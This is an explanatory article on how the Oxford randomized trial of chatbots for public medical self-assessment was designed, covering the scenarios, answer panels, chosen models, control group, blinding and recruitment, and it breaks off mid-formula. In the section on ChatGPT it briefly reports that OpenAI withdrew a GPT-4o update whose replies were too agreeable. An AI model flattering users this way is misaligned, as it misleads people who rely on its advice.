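# How the Oxford randomized trial of chatbots for public medical self-assessment was designed

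## What the trial asked and what it found

In the second half of 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford and several partner institutions ran a randomized trial to find out whether chatbots help members of the public judge their own symptoms. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, gave them written medical cases, and asked them to respond as though they were facing the problem at home. Some participants were given a chatbot to consult, and the rest used whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026.

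These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to text. The researchers wanted to know whether people who can talk to an LLM judge symptoms better than similar people with only their usual sources. Judging symptoms meant working out what might be wrong and deciding what to do about it.

Healthcare providers around the world have proposed LLMs for people's first assessment before they see a clinician, according to the publisher's news release in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. A strategy paper from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) refers to a "new gateway to the healthcare system", which heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* connects with chatbots as a patient's first point of contact. By early 2026, ChatGPT was already receiving more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science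 News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

### Why exam scores could not answer the question

There was already good evidence that LLMs have extensive medical knowledge. VentureBeat's coverage of the trial noted that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could correctly answer 90% of the questions in the US medical licensing exam. *AI medical chatbots*, a column for *The BMJ* (Salisbury, 2026), puts ChatGPT's accuracy on the same exam above 95%. A trial was still worthwhile because knowledge is not all that matters.

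The writer of a medical exam question has already picked out the relevant facts, described them in clinical language and made sure that a right answer exists. A person who feels ill at home has to decide which sensations to mention and how to describe them. They then have to read a reply that may list several possibilities, and choose between going to bed and going to hospital. An exam score measures how an LLM answers a well-prepared question, but not how the question was prepared or what anyone did with the answer.

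Doctors who commented on the trial reached for analogies to explain this. Salisbury compares exam results to the effects of a drug in a test tube, which often fail to carry over to patients, and adds that patients leave out relevant symptoms and include distracting ones because they cannot tell which are which. Rebecca Payne, the general practitioner (GP) who served as the trial's clinical lead, told Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, that "Passing a driving theory test doesn't mean that you are safe to drive". Adam Mahdi, the senior author, made the point without an analogy in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026): "Medicine is messy, is incomplete; it's stochastic." (Stochastic means subject to chance.)

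These remarks are a reason to suspect a gap between exam performance and usefulness, but they don't show that the gap exists or how wide it is. A good enough chatbot might ask for missing details, ignore distracting ones and state its advice so clearly that nobody could misread it. Exam scores would then be a fair guide to its usefulness. Finding out required measuring what happens when people use a chatbot.

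Measuring whether chatbots help people choose the right level of care requires a control group. If four in ten chatbot users chose correctly, that would be a poor result if six in ten did so with a search engine, but an impressive one if only two in ten did. In this trial, the researchers told the control group to use their normal sources. According to *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science*, a set of methodological standards from prevention science, when the control group gets what people would have had anyway, the study tests whether the new option beats the current one. The Oxford trial therefore compared chatbots with ordinary searching and judgement, not with having no help at all or seeing a doctor.

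Random assignment keeps participants from choosing their own group. If they had chosen, the chatbot users might well have been younger, more practised at typing questions into a computer, or more anxious about their health. Any difference in their answers could then have come from those traits. This is called selection bias, and *Choosing and evaluating randomisation methods in clinical trials* gives controlling it as a main reason for assigning people at random.

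The logic is easy to write down. Every participant has two possible results on a given case, one if they use a chatbot and one if they use their usual sources, and the researchers can observe only one of the two. Let *p*(chatbot) be the share of correct answers if everybody in the trial used a chatbot, and *p*(usual) the share if everybody used their usual sources. The researchers want to know

*p*(chatbot) − *p*(usual).

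Neither share is observable, since no group of people can do both. But when chance alone decides who gets the chatbot, the chatbot users' score is an unbiased estimate of *p*(chatbot), and the control group's score is an unbiased estimate of *p*(usual). The difference between the scores estimates the chatbot's average effect, with an error that shrinks as the number of participants grows. Randomization supports only this comparison. It doesn't show, for instance, whether results from written cases would hold for real illnesses.

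### From reading a case to giving two answers

Each participant in the trial begins by reading a scenario, a written description of somebody's symptoms, medical history and circumstances. VentureBeat describes one of the ten scenarios, in which a 20-year-old engineering student develops a crippling headache on a night out with friends. It hurts him to look down, which is an important clue. He also drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished some stressful exams, details that can suggest a more harmless explanation.

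The trial had four arms, or groups to which participants were assigned, and a participant's arm determined what they could do next. In three of the arms, each participant had one LLM to consult: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta, or Command R+ from Cohere. They had to send it at least one message and could send as many more as they liked. The LLM received only what the participant chose to type, not the scenario itself, so if a participant forgot to mention the pain on looking down, the LLM did not have that information.

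The fourth arm was the control group, whose members could use any method they would typically use at home. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* gives an internet search, the NHS website and their own experience as examples.

Every participant then answered the same two questions, according to Payne's own account of the trial, Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. They were asked what condition might explain the symptoms and where the person should seek help. The researchers call the second answer a disposition, meaning a level of care, ranging from looking after oneself at home, through seeing a GP, to calling an ambulance.

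The researchers marked participants' answers against a gold standard, the responses that a team of doctors had agreed were correct. For each scenario, the gold standard consists of a list of relevant conditions, which are the illnesses the doctors accepted, and a correct disposition, or course of action. Participants got the condition question right if they named at least one illness on the list. In the student's case the illness is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which blood floods the space between the brain and the tissues that cover it. VentureBeat gives the correct disposition as an immediate visit to the emergency department.

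The term "gold standard" slightly overstates the certainty of these answers. The student is fictional, so no brain scan can confirm his diagnosis, and the trial counts an answer as correct if it matches the doctors' judgement. This is unlikely to be a problem in a case as clear-cut as the student's, but it matters more where competent doctors might reasonably send the same patient to different places.

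A participant can also get one answer right and the other wrong. Someone who writes "migraine" but heads for the emergency department has the wrong condition and the right disposition. Someone who correctly writes "bleeding on the brain" but books a routine GP appointment has the wrong disposition, and in real life would be in far more danger. This is a good reason to score dispositions separately and give them at least as much attention as diagnoses, which tend to make the headlines. Salisbury similarly argues that much of the difficulty lies in judging risk and urgency.

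The researchers also ran a model-alone test, in which they gave each LLM the scenarios directly to measure what it could do when it had all the facts.

### The main result

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the LLMs, when tested alone, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants who used the same LLMs named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% in the control group. They chose the right disposition in at most 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group.

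### Who ran the trial and who paid for it

Two Oxford departments led the work: the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of digital technology, and the Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences, which studies the medicine GPs practise. Their main outside partner was MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper's eleven authors and their affiliations. Andrew Bean, a doctoral researcher at the Internet Institute, was the lead author. Mahdi, an associate professor there, runs its Reasoning with Machines Lab. Payne works as a GP and holds posts at Oxford and at Bangor University in Wales. The other authors include a doctor at Birmingham Children's Hospital, a biomedical engineer at Oxford, and staff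 of two AI companies, Contextual AI and Factored AI. The team has more expertise in computing than in medicine, and brought in further doctors to help with the scenarios and the gold standard.

Prolific, a company that finds paid volunteers for online research, helped fund the study, as did an Internet Institute research programme funded by the Dieter Schwarz Stiftung, a German foundation. MLCommons helped the researchers use Dynabench, a web platform on which people interact with AI models. Luc Rocher, one of the authors, had grants from the Royal Society and from UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency. Lionel Tarassenko, the biomedical engineer, had support from the National Institute for Health Research's Oxford Biomedical Research Centre.

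OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, which made the three LLMs, do not appear among the funders. Prolific, which does, also supplied the participants through its platform, according to a review of the trial by dhart31, a blogger who drafted it with an AI tool and warns that the tool made many errors. Prolific would not obviously gain from a result for or against chatbots, however, and Bean and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or decision to publish.

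### From plan to publication

The earliest record of the trial is an undated project page, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Self-Diagnosis*. It lists Mahdi as principal investigator and Prolific and the Clarendon Fund, an Oxford scholarship scheme, as funders. The team was then recruiting 1,000 people, about 300 fewer than eventually took part. The project's aim, which the later paper describes a little differently, was to identify the factors that make collaboration between people and LLMs fail, so the team expected some failures from the start and designed the study to find them.

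This kind of expectation is one reason to preregister a study, as the researchers did here. Preregistration means recording the planned methods and analysis before collecting any data, so readers can later check whether the researchers made the comparison they had planned or searched the results for a more striking one.

The team then collected data in late 2024. The review by dhart31 gives the dates as 21 August to 14 October. In April 2025 the team released a preprint, a version of a paper made public before a journal has accepted it, titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Much of the press coverage dates from this stage, including VentureBeat's article and Blackburn's report for the British Medical Association's magazine in July 2025.

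*Nature Medicine* published the final paper on 9 February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public: a randomized preregistered study*. The University of Oxford's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, refers to the published article by the preprint's title, so a reader who sees both titles could easily think there were two trials. The paper appeared about sixteen months after the last participant took part, and by March 2026 OpenAI had phased out the model used in its arm of the trial.

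## Writing ten medical scenarios and agreeing the right answers

All of the trial's percentages depend on ten short texts and on the response that a handful of doctors decided was right for each, so it matters how the doctors decided.

### Who wrote the cases and who set the answers

The first drafts of the scenarios followed guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on how to diagnose and treat illness. Three doctors revised the drafts and agreed unanimously on the correct disposition for each case, meaning the level of care the person should seek. Four other doctors then read the scenarios and listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

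VentureBeat gives a simpler version, in which one team of doctors agreed unanimously on both the conditions and the actions. The two-stage version is probably right, because a journalist short of space is more likely to merge two panels into one than to add a second by mistake. The exact numbers of doctors are less certain than the trial's main results.

Separate doctors are useful because a doctor who writes a case of gallstones already knows the answer and will tend to find the text clearer than it is. Doctors who didn't write the case have only the text to go on, as the participants do. If they also think of gallstones, the text contains enough information for a trained person to reach that diagnosis.

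The dispositions had no equivalent check. According to the two-stage account, the doctors who decided the level of care also helped word the scenarios, so if they disagreed about a case, they could change its details. Making the pain a little worse or adding a fever can turn a borderline case into a clear one. This gives the test clearer right answers, but it tends to exclude the borderline cases that GPs often see.

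### What the cases were

The researchers released the scenarios and the participants' conversations as a public dataset, HELPMed. According to the website AlphaNeural, the dataset includes the full text of the scenarios. Published accounts of the trial identify six or seven of the ten cases, some by symptoms and others by diagnosis.

| Symptoms | Condition | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden severe headache in a student | Subarachnoid haemorrhage | VentureBeat |
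| Attacks of severe abdominal pain | Gallstones | VentureBeat, The Star |
| Exhaustion and breathlessness in a new mother | Not stated (probably anaemia) | University of Oxford |
| Chest pain in pregnancy | Not stated | heise online |
| Bloody diarrhoea | Not stated | heise online |
| Not stated | Common cold | VentureBeat |
| Not stated | Pneumonia | VentureBeat |

The count is uncertain because pneumonia, which can cause chest pain, might be the answer to the pregnancy case. These accounts give the correct disposition only for the headache case.

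Participants worked from the scenarios, so their messages to the chatbots reveal some of the details, though participants may have added some of their own. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from several conversations. One participant wrote as a 26-year-old new mother who was exhausted all the time, got out of breath after minor exertion and had almost fainted that day. A friend had said she looked pale and irritable, and had suggested postnatal depression.

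Paleness, breathlessness and near-fainting all fit anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells. The journal's press release, *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (Nature Asia, 2026), lists anaemia among the trial's conditions. If that is the answer, the friend's suggestion is a well-designed distraction, because it comes from somebody who has seen the patient and would explain the exhaustion and irritability. It would not explain the breathlessness.

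The abdominal case seems to work similarly. Participants described attacks of pain that lasted up to an hour, came on after a big meal or a takeaway, and sometimes ended in vomiting. Because the attacks followed food, a reader may first think of indigestion. To recognize gallstones instead, the reader needs to know the location, severity and frequency of the pain, which VentureBeat reports one participant left out.

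### The student's headache

The most fully reported case is the engineering student whose headache begins on a night out. Besides the pain on looking down, The Star lists a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. A subarachnoid haemorrhage usually starts abruptly, with the pain peaking within a minute or so, while migraines and tension headaches tend to build up. The escaped blood irritates the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, so it hurts to bend the neck forward, which stretches them. Light sensitivity alone is weak evidence because migraine causes it too, but together with a sudden onset and a stiff neck it suggests a haemorrhage.

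Most of the distracting details suggest a condition that will pass. A regular drinker on a night out might be getting a hangover, and a student who has just finished stressful exams might have a tension headache. The six flatmates, however, suggest meningitis, an infection of those same membranes that can spread among people who live close together and also causes headache, a stiff neck and a dislike of light. A participant who suspected meningitis would still have sent the student to hospital, because it is also an emergency.

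VentureBeat gives the correct disposition as an immediate visit to the emergency room, which leaves open how the student gets there. Whether he goes by taxi or ambulance matters fairly little to him, although an ambulance is safer if he might collapse on the way. But the trial treated the emergency room and an ambulance as separate answers, so some participants marked wrong on this case may still have sent him to the emergency room.

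### Why the answers took this form

Doctors usually start with several possible explanations for new symptoms, then narrow them down by examining the patient and ordering tests. The trial needed lists of conditions, rather than a single accepted diagnosis, because a written scenario may not contain enough information to settle on one. In the student's case, for example, a careful doctor could not rule out meningitis from the text alone.

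Since one match was enough, a participant could earn the mark by naming a mild illness from the list while missing a deadly one. The doctors therefore also identified "red flag" conditions, the serious illnesses that a clinician would want to rule out first, so the researchers could check separately whether participants had thought of them.

Generous marking also helps anyone who offers several guesses, as chatbots usually do. In one conversation that Amelung and colleagues reproduce, the chatbot suggested dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar to the new mother in a single reply, giving it four chances to match the list. A disposition allows only one choice. This may partly explain why the LLMs, tested alone, did much better on conditions (94.9%) than on dispositions (56.3%).

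The dispositions followed the British health system. heise online lists the options as self-treatment, a GP, the emergency room and an ambulance. The trial's own researchers, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, give self-care, GP, urgent care and ambulance as examples. Together these make five levels:

1. looking after oneself at home;
2. a routine appointment with a GP;
3. urgent care outside a hospital emergency department;
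4. a hospital emergency department, which the British call A&E;
5. an ambulance.

Using local categories made sense because people can only choose well between services they know. For the same reason, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, accepted only people living in Germany for a similar trial of self-triage (deciding whether and where to seek care). Their participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Someone guessing at random would be right a third of the time with those three options but a fifth of the time with Oxford's five, so the Oxford participants' 44.2% is a better score than it would be on the German scale.

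The scenarios include both everyday and dangerous illnesses, such as a common cold and a brain haemorrhage, so a participant or chatbot that gives the same advice in every case will get some wrong. If every case had been an emergency, always advising hospital would have earned full marks.

The mixture also affects whether people overestimate or underestimate severity, because errors can only be too low when the correct answer is an ambulance and too high when it is to stay at home. Payne and colleagues report that both chatbot users and the control group tended to underestimate severity. That is worrying, but it partly reflects how many of the ten cases were near the top of the scale.

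### How much ten cases can show

The dataset contains 1,800 conversations with chatbots, or about 180 per scenario if they were evenly spread. That is plenty for learning how people handle these ten cases, but it gives much less information about how they would handle others.

Suppose that the effect of having a chatbot differs from illness to illness, with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points. Even with unlimited participants, the average effect over *n* randomly chosen illnesses has a standard error of

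*s* / √*n*.

If *s* were 15 points, ten cases would leave a standard error of nearly 5 points. The control group's lead in naming conditions was at least 12.5 points, which is large enough to be detectable despite that error, but a real difference of 3 or 4 points in dispositions could easily be missed. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula assumes the illnesses were chosen at random, and people selected these deliberately.

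It helps that every arm worked on the same ten scenarios. An unusually hard case lowers everyone's score and largely cancels out when the researchers compare the arms. The scores themselves have no such protection, and they shouldn't be read as success rates for the public at large. To estimate such a rate, one would need to weight each illness by how often it occurs:

overall accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ,

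where *a* is the accuracy on an illness and *w* is that illness's share of all the cases people face. A simple average over ten scenarios gives each one a weight of a tenth. If people were right about colds 80% of the time and about brain haemorrhages 30% of the time, equal weights would give 55%. With 99 colds for every haemorrhage the figure would be 79.5%. *A Data-Driven Framework for Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes from Nationwide Triage Data* raises this problem for expert-written cases in general: they cover a limited range of what patients really have, and they come without population weights.

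Because doctors can disagree about urgency, the LLMs' own score of 56.3% on dispositions is hard to interpret. It could mean that they judge urgency badly. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients interact with AI at the Mass General Brigham hospital group, favours this explanation in The Star. She suggests that LLMs learn mostly from textbooks and case reports and see little of the looser decisions doctors make in practice. But the score could also mean that some cases had two defensible answers, only one of which counted. The three doctors' unanimity makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, particularly if they reached agreement by discussion. A fresh panel of GPs could be given the scenarios to see how often they choose the official disposition. The LLMs' score would look poor if the GPs chose it 95% of the time, but much less so if they chose it 70% of the time.

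Finally, the doctors who wrote the scenarios had already done some of the patient's work. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg objects in heise online that comparing the LLMs "alone" with the LLMs plus users is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably worded the queries for the LLMs alone. The participants had expert help too, since they did not have to notice for themselves that looking down hurt. This made the trial easier than real life, but it was also harder in one way, because a real patient can answer a question that no scenario writer foresaw, such as whether the pain woke them in the night.

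### Cases in patients' own words

One alternative is to let patients write the cases. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for this. ("Vignette" is the usual research term for a written case.) The method is based on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's principle that researchers should sample their test material from the situations to which they want their results to apply. Real cases preserve the links between facts. For example, chest pain with breathlessness is most likely a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. An author who invents patients can break such links without noticing.

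The team collected two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe symptoms and doctors reply. They drew posts at random and filled quotas for each type of symptom, so that the mix of symptoms matched what people enter into symptom-checking apps. They reviewed 526 posts and kept 45, correcting little beyond typing errors and units of measurement. Two doctors then rated each post's urgency independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

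The team compared these posts with 45 older vignettes written by clinicians. LLMs chose the right level of care for 67.6% of the patients' posts and 57.8% of the clinicians' vignettes, and their ranking changed, with Llama 2 rising from last of five to second. Laypeople's average was nearly the same (62.4% against 60.9%), but on cases that needed only self-care, they got 34.6% of the patients' posts right, compared with 46.7% of the clinicians' vignettes.

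Patients' posts would have made the Oxford scenarios more realistic, but such posts can be unevenly spread across levels of urgency. The percentages published by Kopka and colleagues fit a set of 45 posts in which 30 called for a non-emergency visit to a doctor, 13 for self-care and two for emergency care. Somebody who answered "see a doctor" every time would have scored 67%, level with the LLMs and ahead of the laypeople. The LLMs came close to doing this, and were right on 95.3% of the cases that needed a doctor but about 6% of those that needed only self-care. Two emergencies are also too few to show whether people recognize danger. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare and atypical illnesses, and recommend constructed cases for some purposes.

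The posts are a selected sample too. The team excluded any that gave too little detail to judge, such as a single sentence about foot pain, but many people start with that little detail. One Oxford participant opened with "I have a pain in my tummy". Everyone in the sample had also chosen to write to strangers on Reddit, and nobody could ask them for anything they had left out.

The choice between the two approaches depends on the purpose of the study. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, a framework for such tests, says evaluators should first define the use and the target population. Patients' own posts are better for estimating how often the public would choose well day to day, but researchers who want to know whether a chatbot helps someone with a brain haemorrhage have to include a case of one. The Oxford scenarios lean towards the second purpose, though their everyday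 details and false leads make them more realistic than the older clinical vignettes, some of which read like hospital notes.

The German trial partly tests whether the Oxford result depended on doctor-written cases, because Kopka and colleagues used 27 vignettes made by the RepVig method. Each of the 600 participants judged one case, saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada, and then judged the case again. Accuracy did not improve with ChatGPT's advice (54.8% before, 54.2% after), but it rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's. Chatbots' failure to improve people's choice of care is therefore not limited to scenarios written by doctors. However, the German participants read a ready-made reply to the patient's full description, so they could not leave anything out. The trial also did not score them on naming the illness, where Oxford's chatbot users did worse than the control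 group.

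## Choosing three chatbots and a comparison group

After writing the cases, the researchers chose which chatbots to test and what to compare them with. They included each chatbot for a different reason.

### Why these three models

The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o for its popularity, according to VentureBeat. That makes the GPT-4o arm the closest to how people were already using chatbots in 2024, although OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* indicate that people who used ChatGPT without logging in that November got GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

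The researchers chose Llama 3 for its open weights. Meta publishes these weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further on medical text. According to dhart31's review, the researchers saw a mid-sized open model as the most likely base for specialized medical chatbots. But they tested the general version, so the results may not apply to a finished medical product.

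The trial included Command R+ for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant documents and adds their text to the LLM's input, so the reply can draw on both the documents and the LLM's training. A chatbot with RAG could look up NHS guidance before it answers. Command R+ also has open weights, according to a copy of its model card (a summary for developers) published by the hosting company FriendliAI, so the trial had two open models and one closed one.

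Lumley (2026), a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, instead writes in *Medical chatbots* that the researchers picked these LLMs because they recognized nearly every illness and usually gave suitable advice when tested alone. If the researchers had tried many LLMs on the ten scenarios and kept the best, luck would have inflated the model-alone scores and widened the gap between them and the participants' scores. But the LLMs alone chose the right disposition only 56.3% of the time, which would be odd for models selected for their advice. VentureBeat and dhart31 also give broadly the same reasons as each other, with a separate one for each model, so Lumley has probably mistaken a result of the trial for the reason the researchers chose the models.

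All three chatbots were current when the trial began, as heise online notes. On 12 September 2024, about halfway through data collection, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model designed to spend longer reasoning before replying. The trial included no such model.

### Whether Command R+ could search the web

VentureBeat says Command R+ can use RAG to search the open web, and dhart31 lists internet search among the reasons for including it. But the model searched only if a developer's request to it included a setting that named Cohere's web-search connector, as Cohere's *Overview of RAG Connectors* shows. Cohere's *Chat (V1)*, the reference page for the same service, lists the setting as optional and available only on Cohere's own platform. The researchers probably used that platform, judging by dhart31's slightly garbled list of services, so they could have switched search on.

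Neither VentureBeat nor dhart31 reports whether the researchers turned search on. The raw replies might show this, because Cohere's service returned search-based replies with the web pages they drew on and markers linking passages to those pages. Without that evidence, it would be unwise to treat the Command R+ arm as a test of chatbots that look things up. If search was off, all three LLMs answered from their training alone, and the ability for which the researchers chose Command R+ went unused.

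### What participants saw

Participants typed their messages into a chat window on Dynabench, the MLCommons platform. MLCommons had added the window and its connections to LLMs for an earlier project called PRISM, and the Oxford trial reused them, according to MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM*. According to dhart31, the window looked the same whichever LLM was replying.

The replies could be brief. The Star reproduces one conversation in which a participant with the student's case described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room, water and painkillers, but did not ask how the headache had started.

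Participants assigned an LLM had to send it at least one message, so the trial measured the effect of using an LLM rather than just being offered one. This rule could not ensure a serious consultation, since someone could send one vague line, skim the reply and move on to the questions. Requiring more messages, such as five, would have made the conversations longer but less natural, because people at home can stop once a reply seems good enough.

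### How this differed from using ChatGPT

According to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, the researchers accessed the LLMs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. They did not use the companies' own chat products. When a participant sent a message, Dynabench passed it to a service running the LLM and displayed the reply.

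ChatGPT also passes messages to an LLM, but OpenAI chooses which version of the model replies, adds features such as memory of past conversations, and supplies system instructions, which are hidden text that shapes how the LLM behaves. A health service could use such instructions to make an LLM ask how quickly a headache came on before suggesting a cause. According to The Decoder, the trial's prompts lacked "contextual system instructions", which can significantly affect how a model interacts with people.

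Command R+ may have had general instructions that the other two LLMs lacked, because Cohere, its maker, adds a standard set through its service unless the developer supplies another. Cohere calls this set a preamble. That possible difference is one reason to be cautious about small differences between the chatbot arms.

The model in the GPT-4o arm may also have differed slightly from the one in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* lists the GPT-4o used in ChatGPT separately from the plain GPT-4o it offers developers. Willison (2025), in *27th March 2025*, dates the separate listing to August 2024, the month the trial began. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's version on 12 August and 3 September.

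The difference was probably small, since OpenAI described the August update as one that users tended to prefer, not as a major new model. But small updates can change how a chatbot converses. In April 2025, OpenAI announced changes meant to make GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Four days later, it said it had withdrawn its latest update because the replies were too agreeable.

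This instability is also a good reason to use an API. Developers can request a fixed version of a model, so that someone who takes part in October gets the same one as someone who took part in August. Using the same chat window for every LLM also keeps differences in product design out of the comparison. The drawback is that the trial tested LLMs in a fairly bare form. The Decoder suggests that products like ChatGPT are designed to guide users more supportively, which is plausible, but the trial cannot show how much difference that would have made.

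### What the control group's results can be compared with

The control group was told to use "any methods they would typically employ at home", as quoted by VentureBeat. Most of them used Google or another search engine, according to Science News.

Comparing chatbots with these usual sources doesn't explain why the control group was better at naming conditions (47.0% against at most 34.5%). The trial would have needed another group that read the scenarios and answered without help to explain this.

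The trial had no group with neither a chatbot nor a search engine, so its results can't show whether searching helped people or chatbots hindered them. If such a group had scored 35%, the natural conclusion would be that searching helps people and chatbots add almost nothing. If it had scored 47%, searching would appear to add nothing, and chatbots would appear to make people worse at the task. That would be much more worrying, because people would do better with no help than with a chatbot. Lumley calls the controls "unaided lay people", which hides the problem, since most of them used a search engine.

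In the German trial by Kopka and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice barely changed how accurately people chose what care to seek, which suggests that the advice was useless for that choice but not harmful. The finding doesn't cover naming conditions, which is where the Oxford control group had its advantage.

The researchers could also have sent everyone in the control group to one fixed website, such as the NHS's. That would have helped a health service decide whether to direct patients to a chatbot or to its existing pages. The trial would also have been easier to repeat, because a second team could use a saved copy of the same pages, whereas people's usual sources vary and change from year to year. But many people with a new symptom would not go straight to the NHS website, so the result would have been a poorer guide to what happens when people use a chatbot instead of their usual sources.

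The control group had an advantage because they could choose tools they knew well, while chatbot users had to use the LLM they were assigned, and some may rarely have used one. The comparison fairly reflects what would happen if people switched to chatbots immediately, but chatbot users might do better with practice.

### Who knew which group they were in

The Oxford researchers could only partly blind participants. Blinding means keeping people in a trial from knowing which treatment they are getting, so that their expectations do not affect the results. In a drug trial, for example, the control group can take a dummy pill that looks identical to the real one.

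The researchers did not tell chatbot users which LLM they had. Since the window looked the same in all three arms, a participant could not easily trust GPT-4o more because of its maker's reputation, or dismiss Command R+ because they had never heard of it. This protects the comparisons among the LLMs, though perhaps not perfectly, because LLMs have different styles and some will name their maker if asked. dhart31 found no sign that the researchers tested whether participants could tell the LLMs apart.

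Controls, by contrast, knew they had no assigned chatbot. dhart31 wrongly suggests otherwise in the review's summary but corrects the mistake in the introduction. If controls realized other people had been given a chatbot, some might have tried harder to show they could manage without one, and others might have lost interest. These reactions would push the control group's score in opposite directions, and it is hard to know which would be stronger.

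Hiding the chatbot from its users would have been undesirable even if it had been possible, because people who consult a chatbot at home know what they are using. If that knowledge makes them accept the first suggestion without checking it, the lapse is part of the chatbot's real effect and the trial should count it.

### Whether controls could have used AI anyway

Taken literally, the instruction to use any usual method allowed controls to use a chatbot if they normally did. dhart31 cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots for health information. The share among controls in this trial may have been quite different. Science News described most of them as search-engine users, which suggests that at most a minority used chatbots.

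Participants in the control group could also have seen AI-written text without looking for it. Google places AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of some search results. Landi (2024), in *Google bringing artificial intelligence-powered search results to UK*, reported that they launched in the UK on 15 August 2024, six days before the trial began. Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* describes a gradual introduction over several weeks, so someone searching in October was more likely to see a summary than someone searching in August.

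It is unclear how often the summaries appeared for searches about symptoms. The Media Leader's *Google rolls out AI Overviews to six more markets including UK* quotes a Google director who said they were proving particularly helpful for topics including health, but it also notes that they would not appear in every search. Google extended them to more health queries in March 2025, according to eWeek, so they covered fewer during the trial. Controls could therefore have seen AI-written answers, but these sources don't show whether any did.

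A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *c* be the average score with a chatbot, *u* the average score without any AI, and *q* the share of controls who used AI. If that AI was about as useful as the trial's chatbots, the control group's score would be (1 − *q*)*u* + *qc*, and the trial would observe a difference of

*c* − [(1 − *q*)*u* + *qc*] = (1 − *q*)(*c* − *u*).

The observed difference is smaller than the true one but has the same sign. If *q* were one in six, a real 6-point benefit from chatbots in choosing dispositions would have appeared as 5 points, so AI use on that scale could not have hidden a large benefit. It also could not explain why controls did better at naming conditions, because on these assumptions their true lead would have been larger than the observed one.

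The calculation would fail if AI Overviews were much more useful than the chatbots. They might be, since searchers see the summary beside links to other pages and can check it against them. In that case, AI could have contributed to the control group's lead. The trial would still be a fair comparison with people's usual sources, because AI-written summaries were becoming one of those sources.

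## Recruiting participants and assigning them to groups

Most of the detailed participant counts come from dhart31's error-prone review, so they are less certain than the main results. However, the counts for the trial's four arms do add up to 1,298, the total that Bean and colleagues give.

### What it means for the sample to match the population

The researchers recruited English-speaking adults living in the UK from Prolific's pool of paid volunteers. They set targets so that each arm would resemble the UK adult population in age, sex, education and ethnicity.

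This resembles quota sampling, in which researchers decide in advance how many people of each type they want. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Quota sampling guidance* (2018) classes it as a non-probability method, meaning that each person's chance of being chosen is unknown. People who had never heard of Prolific had no chance of joining the trial, even if they fitted a quota.

The ready-made UK sample that Prolific sells is an example of such matching. It combines five age brackets, five ethnic groups and two sexes to make 50 subgroups. Prolific gives each subgroup one place, shares out the rest in line with census figures, and fills the places largely first come, first served. If some are still empty after 48 hours, the researchers can drop the age requirement for them.

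The ready-made sample does not match the population on education, so the Oxford team must have arranged that separately. This was worth doing because a sample that isn't matched on education can include too many graduates. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 people through Prolific in December 2025, matching them to the population on age, gender and region but not education. Nearly 59% had a university degree, well above the national share.

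The trial matched four traits, and the most important one it left unmatched is probably experience with chatbots. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 92.7% had used an LLM. They cite an Ipsos survey for the BBC, published two months later, that put the figure for the UK public at 58%. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports a similar gap in the United States in late 2024, just after the Oxford trial ended. There, 64% of a Prolific sample had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of a sample from Ipsos and similar survey panels.

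Both gaps are about 35 percentage points, which allows a rough estimate of how far the Oxford result might be off. If a chatbot's effect differs between people who have used one before and people who haven't, the error in the average effect is

(share experienced in the sample − share experienced in the population) × (effect on experienced people − effect on inexperienced people).

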